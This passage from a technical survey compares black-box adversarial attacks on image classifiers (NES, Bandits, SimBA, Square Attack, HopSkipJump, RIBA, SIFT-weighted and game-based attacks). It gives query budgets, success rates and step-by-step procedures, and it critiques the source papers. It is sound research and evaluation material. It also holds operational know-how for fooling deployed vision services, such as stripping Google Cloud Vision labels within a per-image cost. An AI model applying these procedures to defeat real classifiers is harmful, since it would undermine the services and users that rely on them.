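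Two patterns in the gradient help the attacker estimate it. First, the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients, where 1 would mean the same direction. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of about 36.

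Their attack, Bandits, is named after a family of problems in which a player learns only the result of the move they chose. The attack keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and works as follows.

1. Move the image a step along v.
2. Draw a random direction u and make two trial directions, v + δu and v − δu.
3. Submit the image shifted slightly along each trial direction.
4. If the loss rises more along v + δu, move v towards u. If it rises more along v − δu, move v away from u.
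5. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Each round uses two queries, whereas NES uses 50 or 100 per step. A single round improves v only slightly, but v carries over to the next round.

Ilyas and colleagues compared NES and Bandits on 10,000 ImageNet images, using untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Under L∞, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. Successful attacks took a mean of 1,735 queries with NES and 1,117 with Bandits. This difference understates the improvement because Bandits also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed a mean of 703 queries.

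Reusing past gradients without tiles halved the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding the tiles produced the rest of the reduction. But on VGG16, an older network, Bandits failed more often than NES under L2 (17.2% against 11.6%), with settings tuned for Inception v3.

In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) repeated one small region across the whole image and did not require the result to resemble an original. Starting from plain grey, they reached a chosen ImageNet class in 1,701 queries on average. This figure isn't comparable with the others here, because a grey image covered in visible noise is not an adversarial example in the sense used so far.

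### Trying a change and keeping it if it helps

An attacker can also skip estimating the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA in fewer than 20 lines of code. The method makes one small change to the image at a time and checks the classifier's score.

Suppose a photograph scores 0.700 for cat, and SimBA randomly picks the blue channel of one pixel. It adds 0.2 to that channel and submits the image. If the cat score drops to 0.698, SimBA keeps the change, and the step takes one query. If the score rises to 0.701, SimBA subtracts 0.2 from the original value and submits again. If that doesn't lower the score either, SimBA restores the original value. In all three cases, it never returns to that channel.

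If each accepted step changes a different dimension by ε, the L2 distance from the original image after T accepted steps is ε√T. For example, 100 steps of 0.2 give a distance of 2, and 400 give a distance of 4. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same distance. Each accepted step took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

Guo and colleagues found that, for 73% of single pixel values, either raising or lowering the value reduced the score. The share was 98% when they replaced single pixel values with smooth wave patterns spread over the image. These patterns come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard way to write an image as a sum of waves. Each wave counts as one direction, which the attack adds or subtracts as before.

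In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, the pixel version of SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images, with a mean of 1,665 queries and a mean L2 distance of 3.98. The wave version, restricted at first to the lowest eighth of the frequencies, succeeded on 97.8% with a mean of 1,283 queries. The restriction saves queries on most images, but some images have no adversarial example within the allowed patterns. In targeted attacks, the wave version needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the pixel version. However, the wave version failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version always succeeded.

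Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, where they tried to remove the top three labels of 50 images. They succeeded on 70% of the images within 5,000 calls, which cost $7.50 per image at the time.

SimBA picks its next dimension uniformly at random. SimBA+, from *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), picks each dimension with a probability proportional to the size of a surrogate model's gradient in that dimension.

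Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes a whole block of pixels with each query. A step of the L∞ version with a limit of 0.05 could go like this:

1. Choose the side of a square from a schedule that starts large and shrinks as the attack goes on. Say it is 30 pixels.
2. Choose a random position for the square.
3. Choose a random sign for each colour, for example plus for red and minus for green and blue.
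4. Inside the square, set red to 0.05 above its original value and the other two colours to 0.05 below theirs.
5. Submit the image. If the margin has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, keep the square. If it hasn't fallen, undo the change.

One query here tests a change to 900 pixels, or 2,700 dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues found that neighbouring slopes are similar, which is a good reason to expect this to work, because a uniform square pushes neighbouring pixels the same way. Every change goes straight to the limit, so the attack searches for an adversarial image within a fixed distance and does not try to keep the perturbation small.

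In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) reran Square Attack and SimBA on Inception v3 with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images, with a mean of 221 queries and a median of 31. SimBA succeeded on 84.8% with a mean of 1,567 queries, but an L∞ limit does not suit SimBA because its step rule controls the L2 distance.

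### When only the label comes back

All these methods rely on a score that changes slightly when the image does. A label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary, so small changes to the original image give no information about the gradient.

Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the classifier already puts in a wrong class, however different it looks from the original. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, then alternates between random moves along the decision boundary and small moves towards the original. When a move brings back the correct label, the attack rejects it and tries another. The image gradually comes to resemble the original while keeping its wrong label. The Brendel–Bethge attack also moves along the boundary towards the original, but it uses gradients to choose its steps.

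Ilyas and colleagues estimate a score from labels alone. They shift the image by tiny random amounts, no more than 0.001 per dimension, and count how many of the shifted copies get the target label. If 40 of 50 do, the image is probably further inside the target class than one where 28 do. NES can then use the count as a confidence score. Each count takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate takes 50 counts, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. This largely explains the median of 2.7 million queries.

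HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it estimates the gradient's direction only at the boundary, where labels are most informative. It first bisects the line between the original and a misclassified image until it has a point almost exactly on the boundary. It then submits randomly shifted copies of that point, roughly half of which get the wrong label. To estimate a direction into the wrong class, it adds the shifts that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that didn't. It takes a step in that direction and bisects towards the original again, which usually gives a boundary point closer to the original.

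Even at the decision boundary, labels give only the sign of the margin, so scores yield a better gradient estimate for the same number of queries. The label-only attacker must also use queries to find the boundary again after every step.

Guo and colleagues compared both kinds of attack in one table, using untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They ran some of the attacks themselves and took the figures for others from earlier papers. The rows below are for attacks on a ResNet-50.

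| Attack | Sees | Mean queries | Mean L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| NES | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |

The Boundary Attack and its low-frequency version are guaranteed a 100% success rate because both start from a misclassified image and keep it misclassified. Their distances from the original image are therefore a better measure. Du and colleagues mention that an attack of this kind can take up to 400,000 queries on a simple CIFAR-10 classifier.

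The row for Bandits is also somewhat suspect. The method's designers reported a mean of 993 queries and a 90.3% success rate on a ResNet-50 under L2. Guo and colleagues ran it with default settings, and the distance limits may also have differed.

### The first results, side by side

The next table collects the main ImageNet figures for the score-based attacks. Those for Square Attack come from the 2026 rerun.

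| Attack | Classifier and goal | Distance | Budget per image | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Inception v3, untargeted | L2, mean 1.20 | about 384,000 | 88.9% | not reported |
| NES (2018) | Inception v3, targeted | L∞ up to 0.05 | 1 million | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Bandits (2018) | Inception v3, untargeted | L∞ | 10,000 | 95.4% | mean 1,117 |
| SimBA (2019) | ResNet-50, untargeted | L2, mean 3.98 | 10,000 steps, at most two queries each | 98.6% | mean 1,665 |
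| Square Attack (2020) | Inception v3, untargeted | L∞ up to 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.6% | mean 221 |

The query counts in the table fell from hundreds of thousands to hundreds in three years, but they come from different tasks. NES had to make the classifier output a chosen class, and ZOO produced much smaller L2 perturbations than SimBA. All the classifiers were undefended. Claims about the methods themselves need comparisons that hold the classifier, goal and distance fixed, such as the comparison of Bandits with NES in *Prior Convictions*.

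### Settling on a wrong class early

SimBA lowers the score of the correct class, regardless of which other classes gain probability. Tariolle and Yger (2026) argue in *Opportunistic Target Selection* that this wastes queries through what they call class drift. The image may move towards "dog" for a while and then towards "fox", losing its progress towards "dog".

Their remedy is a wrapper that runs an existing attack as usual for a few steps, then targets the highest-ranked wrong class for the rest of the run. Switching after anywhere from 5 to 500 steps gave statistically indistinguishable results.

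Tariolle and Yger tested the wrapper on five ImageNet classifiers, using three attacks and 100 images. They ran each combination in three modes: untargeted, with the wrapper, and with a target known from an earlier untargeted run on the same image. This made 4,500 runs in total. The L∞ limit was 8/255 (about 0.031), and the budget was 10,000 iterations (5,000 for Bandits). The table shows success rates without and with the wrapper.

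| Classifier | SimBA | Square Attack, cross-entropy loss | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43% → 70% | 81% → 94% | 25% → 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% → 52% | 100% → 100% | 28% → 24% |
| VGG-16 | 84% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 41% |
| All five | 67% → 75% | 96% → 99% | 37% → 34% |

SimBA and Square Attack, which both search at random, gained most on ResNet-50. With the wrapper, they came close to the runs given the target in advance, which reached 70% and 95% on that model. Choosing a wrong class at random brought SimBA down to 14%, so the benefit comes from picking a nearby class.

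The wrapper improves only a weaker version of Square Attack, in which Tariolle and Yger deliberately replaced the normal margin loss with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, whereas the margin loss already includes the strongest wrong class and updates it at every step. With the margin loss, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images on ResNet-50 with or without the wrapper, given 15,000 iterations.

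The same may be true of SimBA. Tariolle and Yger say that a margin loss can't simply replace the wrapper because it needs the logits at every step. But an attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute the logit gap from their logarithms, as ZOO does. Tariolle and Yger did not test SimBA with such a loss, so whether the wrapper would still help is unknown.

Bandits showed no significant change. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to its gradient estimate, which already gives the search a direction. Their explanation is plausible, but Bandits performed badly in these tests, so the result is weak evidence about the attack when it works. It succeeded on 25% of images on ResNet-50, whereas its designers had reported 96.6% under L∞ with a budget of 10,000 queries.

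The wrapper also made no significant difference on two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks. On one of them, a ResNet-50, most images were either successfully attacked within 100 iterations or survived the whole budget, so a better direction could help in only a few cases. The exploration phase may also be unnecessary. With SimBA, targeting the runner-up class of the unaltered image gave 79%, compared with 80% when exploration was used. With Square Attack and cross-entropy, both approaches gave 96%.

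### Learning a model of the answers

RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through rewards. It trains two small components from scratch for each image, an actor and a critic. The actor has a mean and a spread for every dimension, and RIBA proposes perturbations by drawing random values from them. The critic is a network with a single hidden layer of six units that predicts how well a perturbation will do. The reward is the log probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, which is ZOO's untargeted loss with the sign reversed.

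For each query, RIBA does the following:

1. Draw a perturbation from the actor and submit the altered image.
2. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise, store the perturbation with its reward.
3. Update the critic 40 times so that its predictions fit the stored rewards.
4. Update the actor 120 times so that it proposes perturbations that the critic rates highly.

The last two steps use no queries. The critic is in effect a small surrogate model, valid only around one image, and the attacker can compute its gradient directly. RIBA thus replaces some queries with computation on the attacker's own machine.

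Krone and colleagues compared it with Square Attack at a budget of 10,000 queries. The L∞ limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images in every test.

| Classifier | Square Attack, mean / median queries | RIBA, mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

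RIBA clearly outperforms Square Attack on CIFAR-10, although Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the same classifier and ran Square Attack with its suggested settings. Results on ImageNet are mixed. The paper's abstract reports that RIBA needs 22.5% fewer queries on ViT-B/16, a transformer, but that figure is the median. The mean is 52% higher, so an attacker who pays per query and has many images to attack would spend more with RIBA. On Inception v3, Square Attack has both the lower median and the lower mean.

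Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's quick successes to its starting perturbation, which its designers chose with convolutional networks in mind. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, RIBA needed fewer queries, with a mean of 2,069 compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. Those means exclude images on which an attack failed. RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 images and Square Attack on four.

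One test removed the logarithm from the reward, and the mean number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579. This supports ZOO's choice of loss much more strongly than the evidence Chen and colleagues had given, at least for an attack of this type.

RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once. With batches of eight, it needed 24 calls to the classifier instead of 107. This would help an attacker slowed by waiting for replies, but not one who pays per image, since 24 batches of eight are 192 images. Krone and colleagues describe batching for a single image as unique to RIBA, but the 50 images used for an NES estimate are also independent of one another, so they could be batched too, and ZOO already evaluated its 128 dimensions together.

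In a test on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, RIBA fooled the model on 18 of 100 images, the same rate as PGD with 10,000 gradient steps. The test didn't include Square Attack, so it can't show whether the learned critic was responsible.

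## How are image features turned into weights for a perturbation?

SimBA picks its next dimension at random, and Square Attack picks a random place for each square, so either can use queries on parts of the picture that hardly affect the prediction, such as a patch of empty sky. A feature-weighted attack favours some pixels over others. Its feature weights are the probabilities or priorities it gives to features or pixels when choosing what to change.

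An attacker can get these weights from the image itself, from a surrogate model or from the target model's outputs. Wicker and colleagues start with the image, which requires no queries to the target. They assume that a classifier depends on mostly the same parts of an image as a person does, and they find those parts with an established computer vision method.

### Finding keypoints with SIFT

The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, finds distinctive spots in an image without a neural network. It blurs the image by different amounts and subtracts each blurred version from the next, which leaves only the details that the extra blur removed.

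A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In a row of dark pixels (value 0) with one bright pixel (value 1), a light blur with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 leaves 0.5 at the bright pixel and 0.25 on either side. A stronger blur with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 leaves 0.375 at the bright pixel and 0.25 on either side. The difference between the two blurs is 0.125 at the bright pixel and 0 next to it, so the spot stands out. In an evenly coloured area, both blurs return the original colour, so the difference is 0 everywhere.

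SIFT then looks for extrema by comparing each pixel of a difference image with its eight neighbours, and with the nine pixels around the same position at each of the next lower and next higher levels of blur. A pixel whose value is higher or lower than all 26 becomes a keypoint. SIFT also halves the width and height of the image and repeats the process to pick up larger structures. Because it searches at many scales, it tends to find the same keypoints when an object appears larger, smaller or rotated.

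Wicker and colleagues keep four numbers for each keypoint: two coordinates, a size and a response strength. In their account, the size comes from how sharply the brightness changes at the keypoint, and the response reflects how persistently it appears across levels of blur.

### From keypoints to pixel probabilities

Keypoints alone would leave many pixels out of reach, so Wicker and colleagues spread each keypoint over its surroundings with a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve. For keypoint i at position (xᵢ, yᵢ) with size sᵢ, the Gaussian is

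Gᵢ(x, y) = 1/(2πsᵢ²) · exp( −[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²] / 2sᵢ² )

Each keypoint also gets a weight, its share of the total response:

wᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

The probability of drawing the pixel at (x, y) is then the weighted sum of all the Gaussians:

P(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Gᵢ(x, y)

This is a Gaussian mixture. Every pixel has some chance of selection, but pixels near strong keypoints have a much better one.

Suppose an image has two keypoints with responses of 0.06 and 0.02. Their weights are 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 and 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. If the keypoints have sizes of 2 and 4 and are far enough apart to ignore the overlap, the probabilities at the two centres are as follows.

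| | Response | Weight | Size | Height of the Gaussian at its centre | Probability of the centre pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First keypoint | 0.06 | 0.75 | 2 | 1/(8π) ≈ 0.040 | 3.0% |
| Second keypoint | 0.02 | 0.25 | 4 | 1/(32π) ≈ 0.010 | 0.25% |

The first centre is about 12 times as likely to be drawn as the second. The responses account for a factor of three and the sizes for a factor of four, because the larger keypoint spreads its probability over four times the area. About 65% of all draws land within four pixels of the first centre, an area of roughly 50 pixels. In a 32 by 32 image, a uniform draw would land there about 5% of the time.

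The paper's text describes the size as the variance of the Gaussian, but its formula squares the size, which makes it the standard deviation. The table treats the size as the standard deviation, as in the formula. If the size were the variance, the ratio would be 6.

A more serious slip is that the paper's printed formula multiplies the Gaussians for the keypoints, when a mixture should add them. The weights would then have no effect, because they would multiply into a single constant that disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The peak would also be in the wrong place. If the two keypoints are at x = 10 and x = 20, the product has a single peak at x = 12.

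The procedure in the appendix does amount to a sum, because the attack first picks a keypoint according to the weights and then draws a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian. The keypoint has to be picked first because the paper also treats the horizontal and vertical coordinates as independent, which is true within one keypoint's Gaussian but not in the mixture. Suppose there are keypoints at (10, 10) and (20, 20), one weighted 0.75 and the other 0.25. If a program draws each coordinate from its own mixture, it will combine one keypoint's column with the other's row in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of draws, and end up near (10, 20) or (20, 10).

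### The weights are only a starting point

SIFT finds structure in the image without using the classifier. Wicker and colleagues accept that the features a network uses may differ from SIFT's, so their attack revises the weights as the classifier returns outputs. If changes around a keypoint lead to an adversarial example close to the original, the attack chooses that keypoint more often. These updates are part of a two-player game in which one player picks keypoints and the other picks pixels.

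To illustrate the updates, Wicker and colleagues print the final distributions from attacks towards four target classes (crane, fountain, castle and bell). They call the differences subtle but crucial, but each distribution comes from a single run, so some may be due to random sampling.

They also point out that well-placed white pixels can make a network detect a structure that isn't there. This is a reason for some caution about SIFT weights, because the best place to fake a structure may be a blank area, where SIFT finds no keypoints and the initial probability is low. According to Wicker and colleagues, the search would eventually learn useful weights even from a random starting distribution, though more slowly, so SIFT can save queries but isn't essential to the attack.

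### Changing the chosen pixel

Wicker and colleagues define a manipulation by a set of chosen pixels, a step size τ and an instruction, plus or minus. Plus adds τ to every channel of those pixels, and minus subtracts it. Any value that would leave the valid range stops at the limit.

If τ = 0.1 and the instruction is plus, a pixel with values (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0.3). All three channels change by the same amount, so the pixel gets brighter or darker and its hue changes little.

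In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues replaced the small step with a jump to the highest or lowest value. The same pixel then becomes either white (1, 1, 1) or black (0, 0, 0). This leaves only two options per pixel, or 2,048 possible first moves on a 32 by 32 image.

The jump suits the L0 distance but not L2, because turning this one pixel white gives an L2 distance of 1.17, compared with 0.17 for the step of 0.1.

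*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) extended the method and made the basic move smaller. Each move changes one dimension by one step of τ, so the attack can raise a pixel's red channel without changing green or blue.

### Dividing the image into separate features

In a Gaussian mixture, a pixel between two keypoints belongs partly to both. Wu and colleagues instead define features as a partition, in which every dimension belongs to exactly one feature, because in one version of their game an opponent decides which feature the attacker may change. One way to get a partition from keypoints is to assign each pixel to the keypoint whose weighted Gaussian is highest there.

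An image can also be divided into superpixels, which are clusters of similar pixels, such as a patch of grass or part of a roof. Wu and colleagues illustrate superpixels made by applying K-means clustering to colour values. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of cluster centres, assigns each pixel to the centre it most resembles, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

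Like SIFT, superpixel clustering requires only the image. But superpixels have no response strength, so the clustering doesn't show which to try first. An attacker can start with equal weights and adjust them based on the classifier's answers, or rank the superpixels with one of the methods below.

### Weights from the target or a surrogate

In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues used the target network to partition an image's dimensions. They measured how sensitive the classification is to each dimension, ranked the dimensions by sensitivity and divided them into groups in that order. They adapted this method from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which concerns how many entries of an image an attacker has to change. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, they formed ten groups, and the most sensitive groups roughly traced the ship's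 outline. Changing a single dimension in any of the top three groups was enough to make the network misclassify the picture.

Wu and colleagues call this approach grey-box and SIFT black-box. Unlike NIST's grey-box attacker, someone who measures sensitivity doesn't need to know anything about the model's internals. An attacker who sees scores can use one-sided finite differences, which take about 150,000 queries for a 224 by 224 photograph before the attack begins. An attacker with access to gradients can get comparable information from one backward pass. In both cases the ranking describes the original image, so it may become outdated as the attack changes the image.

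A surrogate model can provide weights without any queries to the target. In *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) run the image through a surrogate and compute a class activation map, which highlights the regions that contributed to the predicted class. They turn the map into a mask that allows changes only to pixels with nonzero values.

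An evolutionary algorithm then searches within the mask. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and varies them, and retains those that do well on two goals: lowering the target's confidence in the correct class and keeping the L2 distance small. The mask shrinks the search space, which matters for photographs with more than 100,000 dimensions.

Wang and colleagues discard most of the information in the map, since a pixel barely above zero counts the same as the brightest one. Their mask is also fixed, so if the surrogate attends to the wrong part of the picture, the search can never leave it. A Gaussian mixture gives every pixel some chance of being chosen. SimBA+ avoids the problem by turning the surrogate's information into probabilities.

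| Source of the weights | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT keypoints | the image | a probability for every pixel |
| Superpixels | the image | groups of similar pixels, unranked |
| Attention map | the image and a surrogate model | a yes/no mask |
| Measured sensitivity | the target's scores or gradients | a ranking of the dimensions |
| JSMA's saliency scores | the target's Jacobian | a ranking of pixel pairs |

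More access to the target model gives weights that match its behaviour more closely. These weights may not be worth the extra queries, because an attacker could use the same queries for the attack itself.

### Finding influential pixels from the answers

An attack can also find influential pixels while perturbing them. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) began with an even simpler test. They picked one pixel at random, gave it an extreme value and checked whether the label changed. With the strongest setting on CIFAR-10, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels were each enough to change the label, so the choice of pixel hardly mattered. But this setting used values far outside the valid range, so the results were not real images.

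To get valid images, they developed a local search that selects pixels more carefully:

1. Choose 10% of the pixels at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, submit a copy of the current image with only that pixel set to a strong test value, and record the confidence in the correct class.
3. Select the five pixels that reduced the confidence most.
4. Change those five in the current image, this time keeping every value valid.
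5. Submit the result and stop if the label is wrong.
6. Otherwise, take all pixels within five rows and columns of the selected ones as the new candidates and return to step 2.

The search runs for at most 150 rounds, so it can change no more than 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it does not change that pixel again for the next 30 rounds. It makes the test value stronger when the network's confidence remains high and weaker when the confidence has dropped below about 0.3.

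Step 4 multiplies each channel by 1.5, and results beyond the limits wrap around. The images are normalised to values on both sides of zero, so values near a limit jump to the opposite sign. If the range is −1 to 1, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.6, but 0.8 would become 1.2 and wraps around to −0.8.

Step 3 of the printed pseudo-code has an error. It sorts the test images from highest to lowest confidence and takes the first five, which would select the least useful pixels. The accompanying text makes clear that the search should favour the largest drops in confidence.

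This is a score-based attack, but it needs only the confidence in the correct class and a check on the predicted label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan put no limit on the test values in step 2, so some queries may not be valid images even though the final result is. A service that accepts only ordinary image files could not process those queries.

### How well the local search works

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report each network's error rate before and after the attack. The rate after the attack includes images the network had already misclassified. To correct for this, the fourth column gives the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, assuming that the images misclassified at the start stayed misclassified.

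| Images and network | Error before | Error after | Correct images turned | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 11.7% | 97.6% | 97% | 3.75% |
| STL10 (96 by 96 pixels), Network-in-Network | 29.8% | 58.2% | 40% | 1.20% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 0.55% |

The local search works very well on small images and unevenly on larger ones. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan consider it more effective than the fast gradient sign method, but the gradient method reached an error rate of 85% on VGG-19, well above the local search's rate. On several other networks, the gradient method didn't produce a single adversarial image, which they attribute to batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales the signals between layers. A fault in the baseline seems at least as likely, given how easily gradient-based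 attacks fool undefended networks elsewhere.

They describe the number of queries as small without reporting it, but their settings allow an estimate. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the first round tests about 5,000 pixels. Each later round tests up to 605 pixels, in five 11 by 11 squares. The attack changed around 200 pixels per ImageNet photograph, which takes at least 40 rounds. Forty rounds could use up to about 29,000 queries, or fewer if the squares overlap.

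Similar networks appear to share some influential pixels. Between 25% and 43% of the images that fooled one CIFAR-10 network also fooled versions with a different learning rate, filter size or number of layers. This somewhat supports using weights from a surrogate, at least when it closely resembles the target.

### The overlap with saliency

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also checked whether their search finds the pixels a white-box attacker would pick. For each pixel, they computed the slope of the correct class's probability with respect to each colour channel and took the largest absolute value as the pixel's saliency. The top 10% of pixels by saliency contained, on average, more than 23% of the pixels the search had changed. With 200 changed pixels, that is about 46, compared with 20 if the pixels were chosen at random.

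The search thus recovers part of the gradient's ranking from scores alone. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the 200 pixels as independent. The search looks for new pixels next to previous ones, so clusters tend to fall inside or outside the salient area together. Still, luck is an unlikely explanation because the figure is an average over many images.

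The reason for the overlap is less clear. Salient pixels often lie on the main object, so a search that favoured the object for any reason would select some of them. A perfect match was unlikely because the search starts from a random tenth of the pixels and makes large changes, whereas saliency measures the effect of tiny changes.

The saliency came from the target's own gradient, so the result isn't evidence for SIFT weights. It also doesn't establish that an attacker should change only salient pixels, because roughly three quarters of the pixels that the search changed were outside the top 10% by saliency. A mask limited to the top 10% would have excluded them.

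## How does finding the smallest adversarial example become a two-player game?

Each time a feature-weighted attack changes the image, it picks a feature, then picks which pixels in that feature to change and in which direction. Wicker and colleagues treat these two choices as the moves of two players who take turns. Player I makes the first choice and player II makes the second. Both players are parts of the same attack program.

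In other work in this field, "game" usually means a contest between an attacker and a defender. According to *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024), Gilmer and colleagues were among the first to describe adversarial examples as a security game, where it matters who moves first and whether the game repeats. In Wicker and colleagues' game, neither player defends the classifier, which only answers queries.

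### States, moves and the end of play

Each state of the game is an image, and play starts from the original image x. Player I picks a feature of the current image, which leaves the image unchanged. Player II then picks a set of dimensions and a direction, plus or minus, and the attack changes those dimensions by one step in that direction. The resulting image is the next state, and player I moves again.

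After each change, the attack checks the new image x′. Play stops if either of these is true:

- The classifier puts x′ in the target class.
- ‖x′ − x‖ > d, so the image has left the ball of radius d around the original.

The formal game is a targeted attack, so a misclassification stops play only if the image is assigned to the target class. In the untargeted version, any misclassification stops play.

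A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move based on the game so far, and it may include random choices. Wicker and colleagues state that player I needs neither memory nor randomness. Each image has one best feature to name, however play arrived at that image. Randomness isn't needed because both players see everything, unlike in games like poker, where it hides information from the other player.

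### Why the reward is one over the distance

When play stops at x′, the reward is

R = 1 / ‖x′ − x‖

Player I tries to maximize the reward, which is 1 divided by the distance between the final image and the original. An adversarial example inside the ball of radius d around the original image is at most d away, so its reward is at least 1/d. An image outside the ball is more than d away, so its reward is less than 1/d. Leaving the ball is therefore always worse than finding an adversarial example inside it. If d is three pixels, for example, an adversarial example gives a reward of 1/2 at two pixels and 1/3 at three, while leaving the ball at four pixels gives 1/4. The distance is never zero when play stops, because the original image is not in the target class.

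Near the edge of the ball, the rewards for success and failure are almost equal. With d = 20 pixels, an adversarial example at the edge has a reward of 0.050, and leaving the ball at 21 pixels gives 0.048. This doesn't change the best possible play, but a search that averages rewards over many plays can learn very little in that region.

### A game with four pixels

A tiny example is enough to show how the players' roles affect the result. Take an image with four pixels, all switched off. Feature A contains pixels 1 and 2, and feature B contains pixels 3 and 4. Player II switches on one pixel per turn, and nobody can switch a pixel off again. Writing p₁ = 1 when pixel 1 is on and 0 when it is off, and so on for the others, the label flips when

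4p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ ≥ 6

The distance is the number of pixels switched on, and d = 4, so every play stays inside the ball. Pixel 1 has the most influence but can't flip the label alone. The smallest adversarial examples switch on two pixels, either 1 and 3 or 1 and 4.

The original game has no rule against switching pixels off. Wicker and colleagues argue that every play must eventually stop, but their rules allow player II to brighten a pixel, darken it again and repeat this forever. A player who wants a small distance has no reason to do this, but one who wants to keep the attack from succeeding does, so a game with an opponent needs a rule of this kind.

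### Three roles for player II

Player I always wants the largest reward. Wicker and colleagues consider three possible roles for player II.

- A cooperator also wants the largest reward.
- An adversary wants the smallest.
- "Nature", or chance, has no goal. It draws pixels at random according to the keypoint weights and picks plus or minus at random.

The table shows the best play in the four-pixel game with a cooperator and with an adversary. Each cell gives the feature that player I names, the pixel that player II switches on and the new total.

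| Turn | Cooperator | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, pixel 1, total 4 | A, pixel 2, total 1 |
| 2 | B, pixel 3, total 6: label flips | A, pixel 1, total 5 |
| 3 | | B, pixel 3, total 7: label flips |

If player II cooperates, the game ends after two pixels are changed. If player II is adversarial, it responds to player I's first choice of A by changing pixel 2, which doesn't help player I. Player I then chooses A again, so player II must change pixel 1. Changing either pixel in B then ends the game, for a total of three pixels.

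Player I needs at least three pixels to flip the label against this adversary. The label can't flip without pixel 1, because the other three pixels add up to only 5. The adversary can hold pixel 1 back until pixel 2 is on, and those two also add up to only 5, so Player I always needs a third pixel.

Now suppose player II picks uniformly at random from the pixels in the named feature that are still off. Player I names A. Half the time, pixel 1 comes on, and naming B next finishes the attack at two pixels. The other half, pixel 2 comes on and the attack takes three pixels. The mean distance is 2.5, and the mean reward is (1/2 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.42.

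Maximising the mean reward isn't quite the same as minimising the mean distance. An equal chance of a distance of two or four pixels has a mean reward of 0.375, while a guaranteed distance of three pixels has a reward of 0.333, although the mean distance is three in both cases. With chance as player II, the 2018 reward therefore favours risky features that sometimes give a very small perturbation.

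### The severity interval

Wicker and colleagues call the distance to an adversarial example its severity. They define a severity interval from the distance found with a cooperator to the distance found with an adversary. In the four-pixel game, this interval is [2, 3].

Once player I has chosen the features well, a wider interval means that success at a small distance depends more on finding particular pixels. If the interval is narrow, almost any pixels in those features will do. Wicker and colleagues defined the interval but did not measure one, because they used only the cooperator in their experiments.

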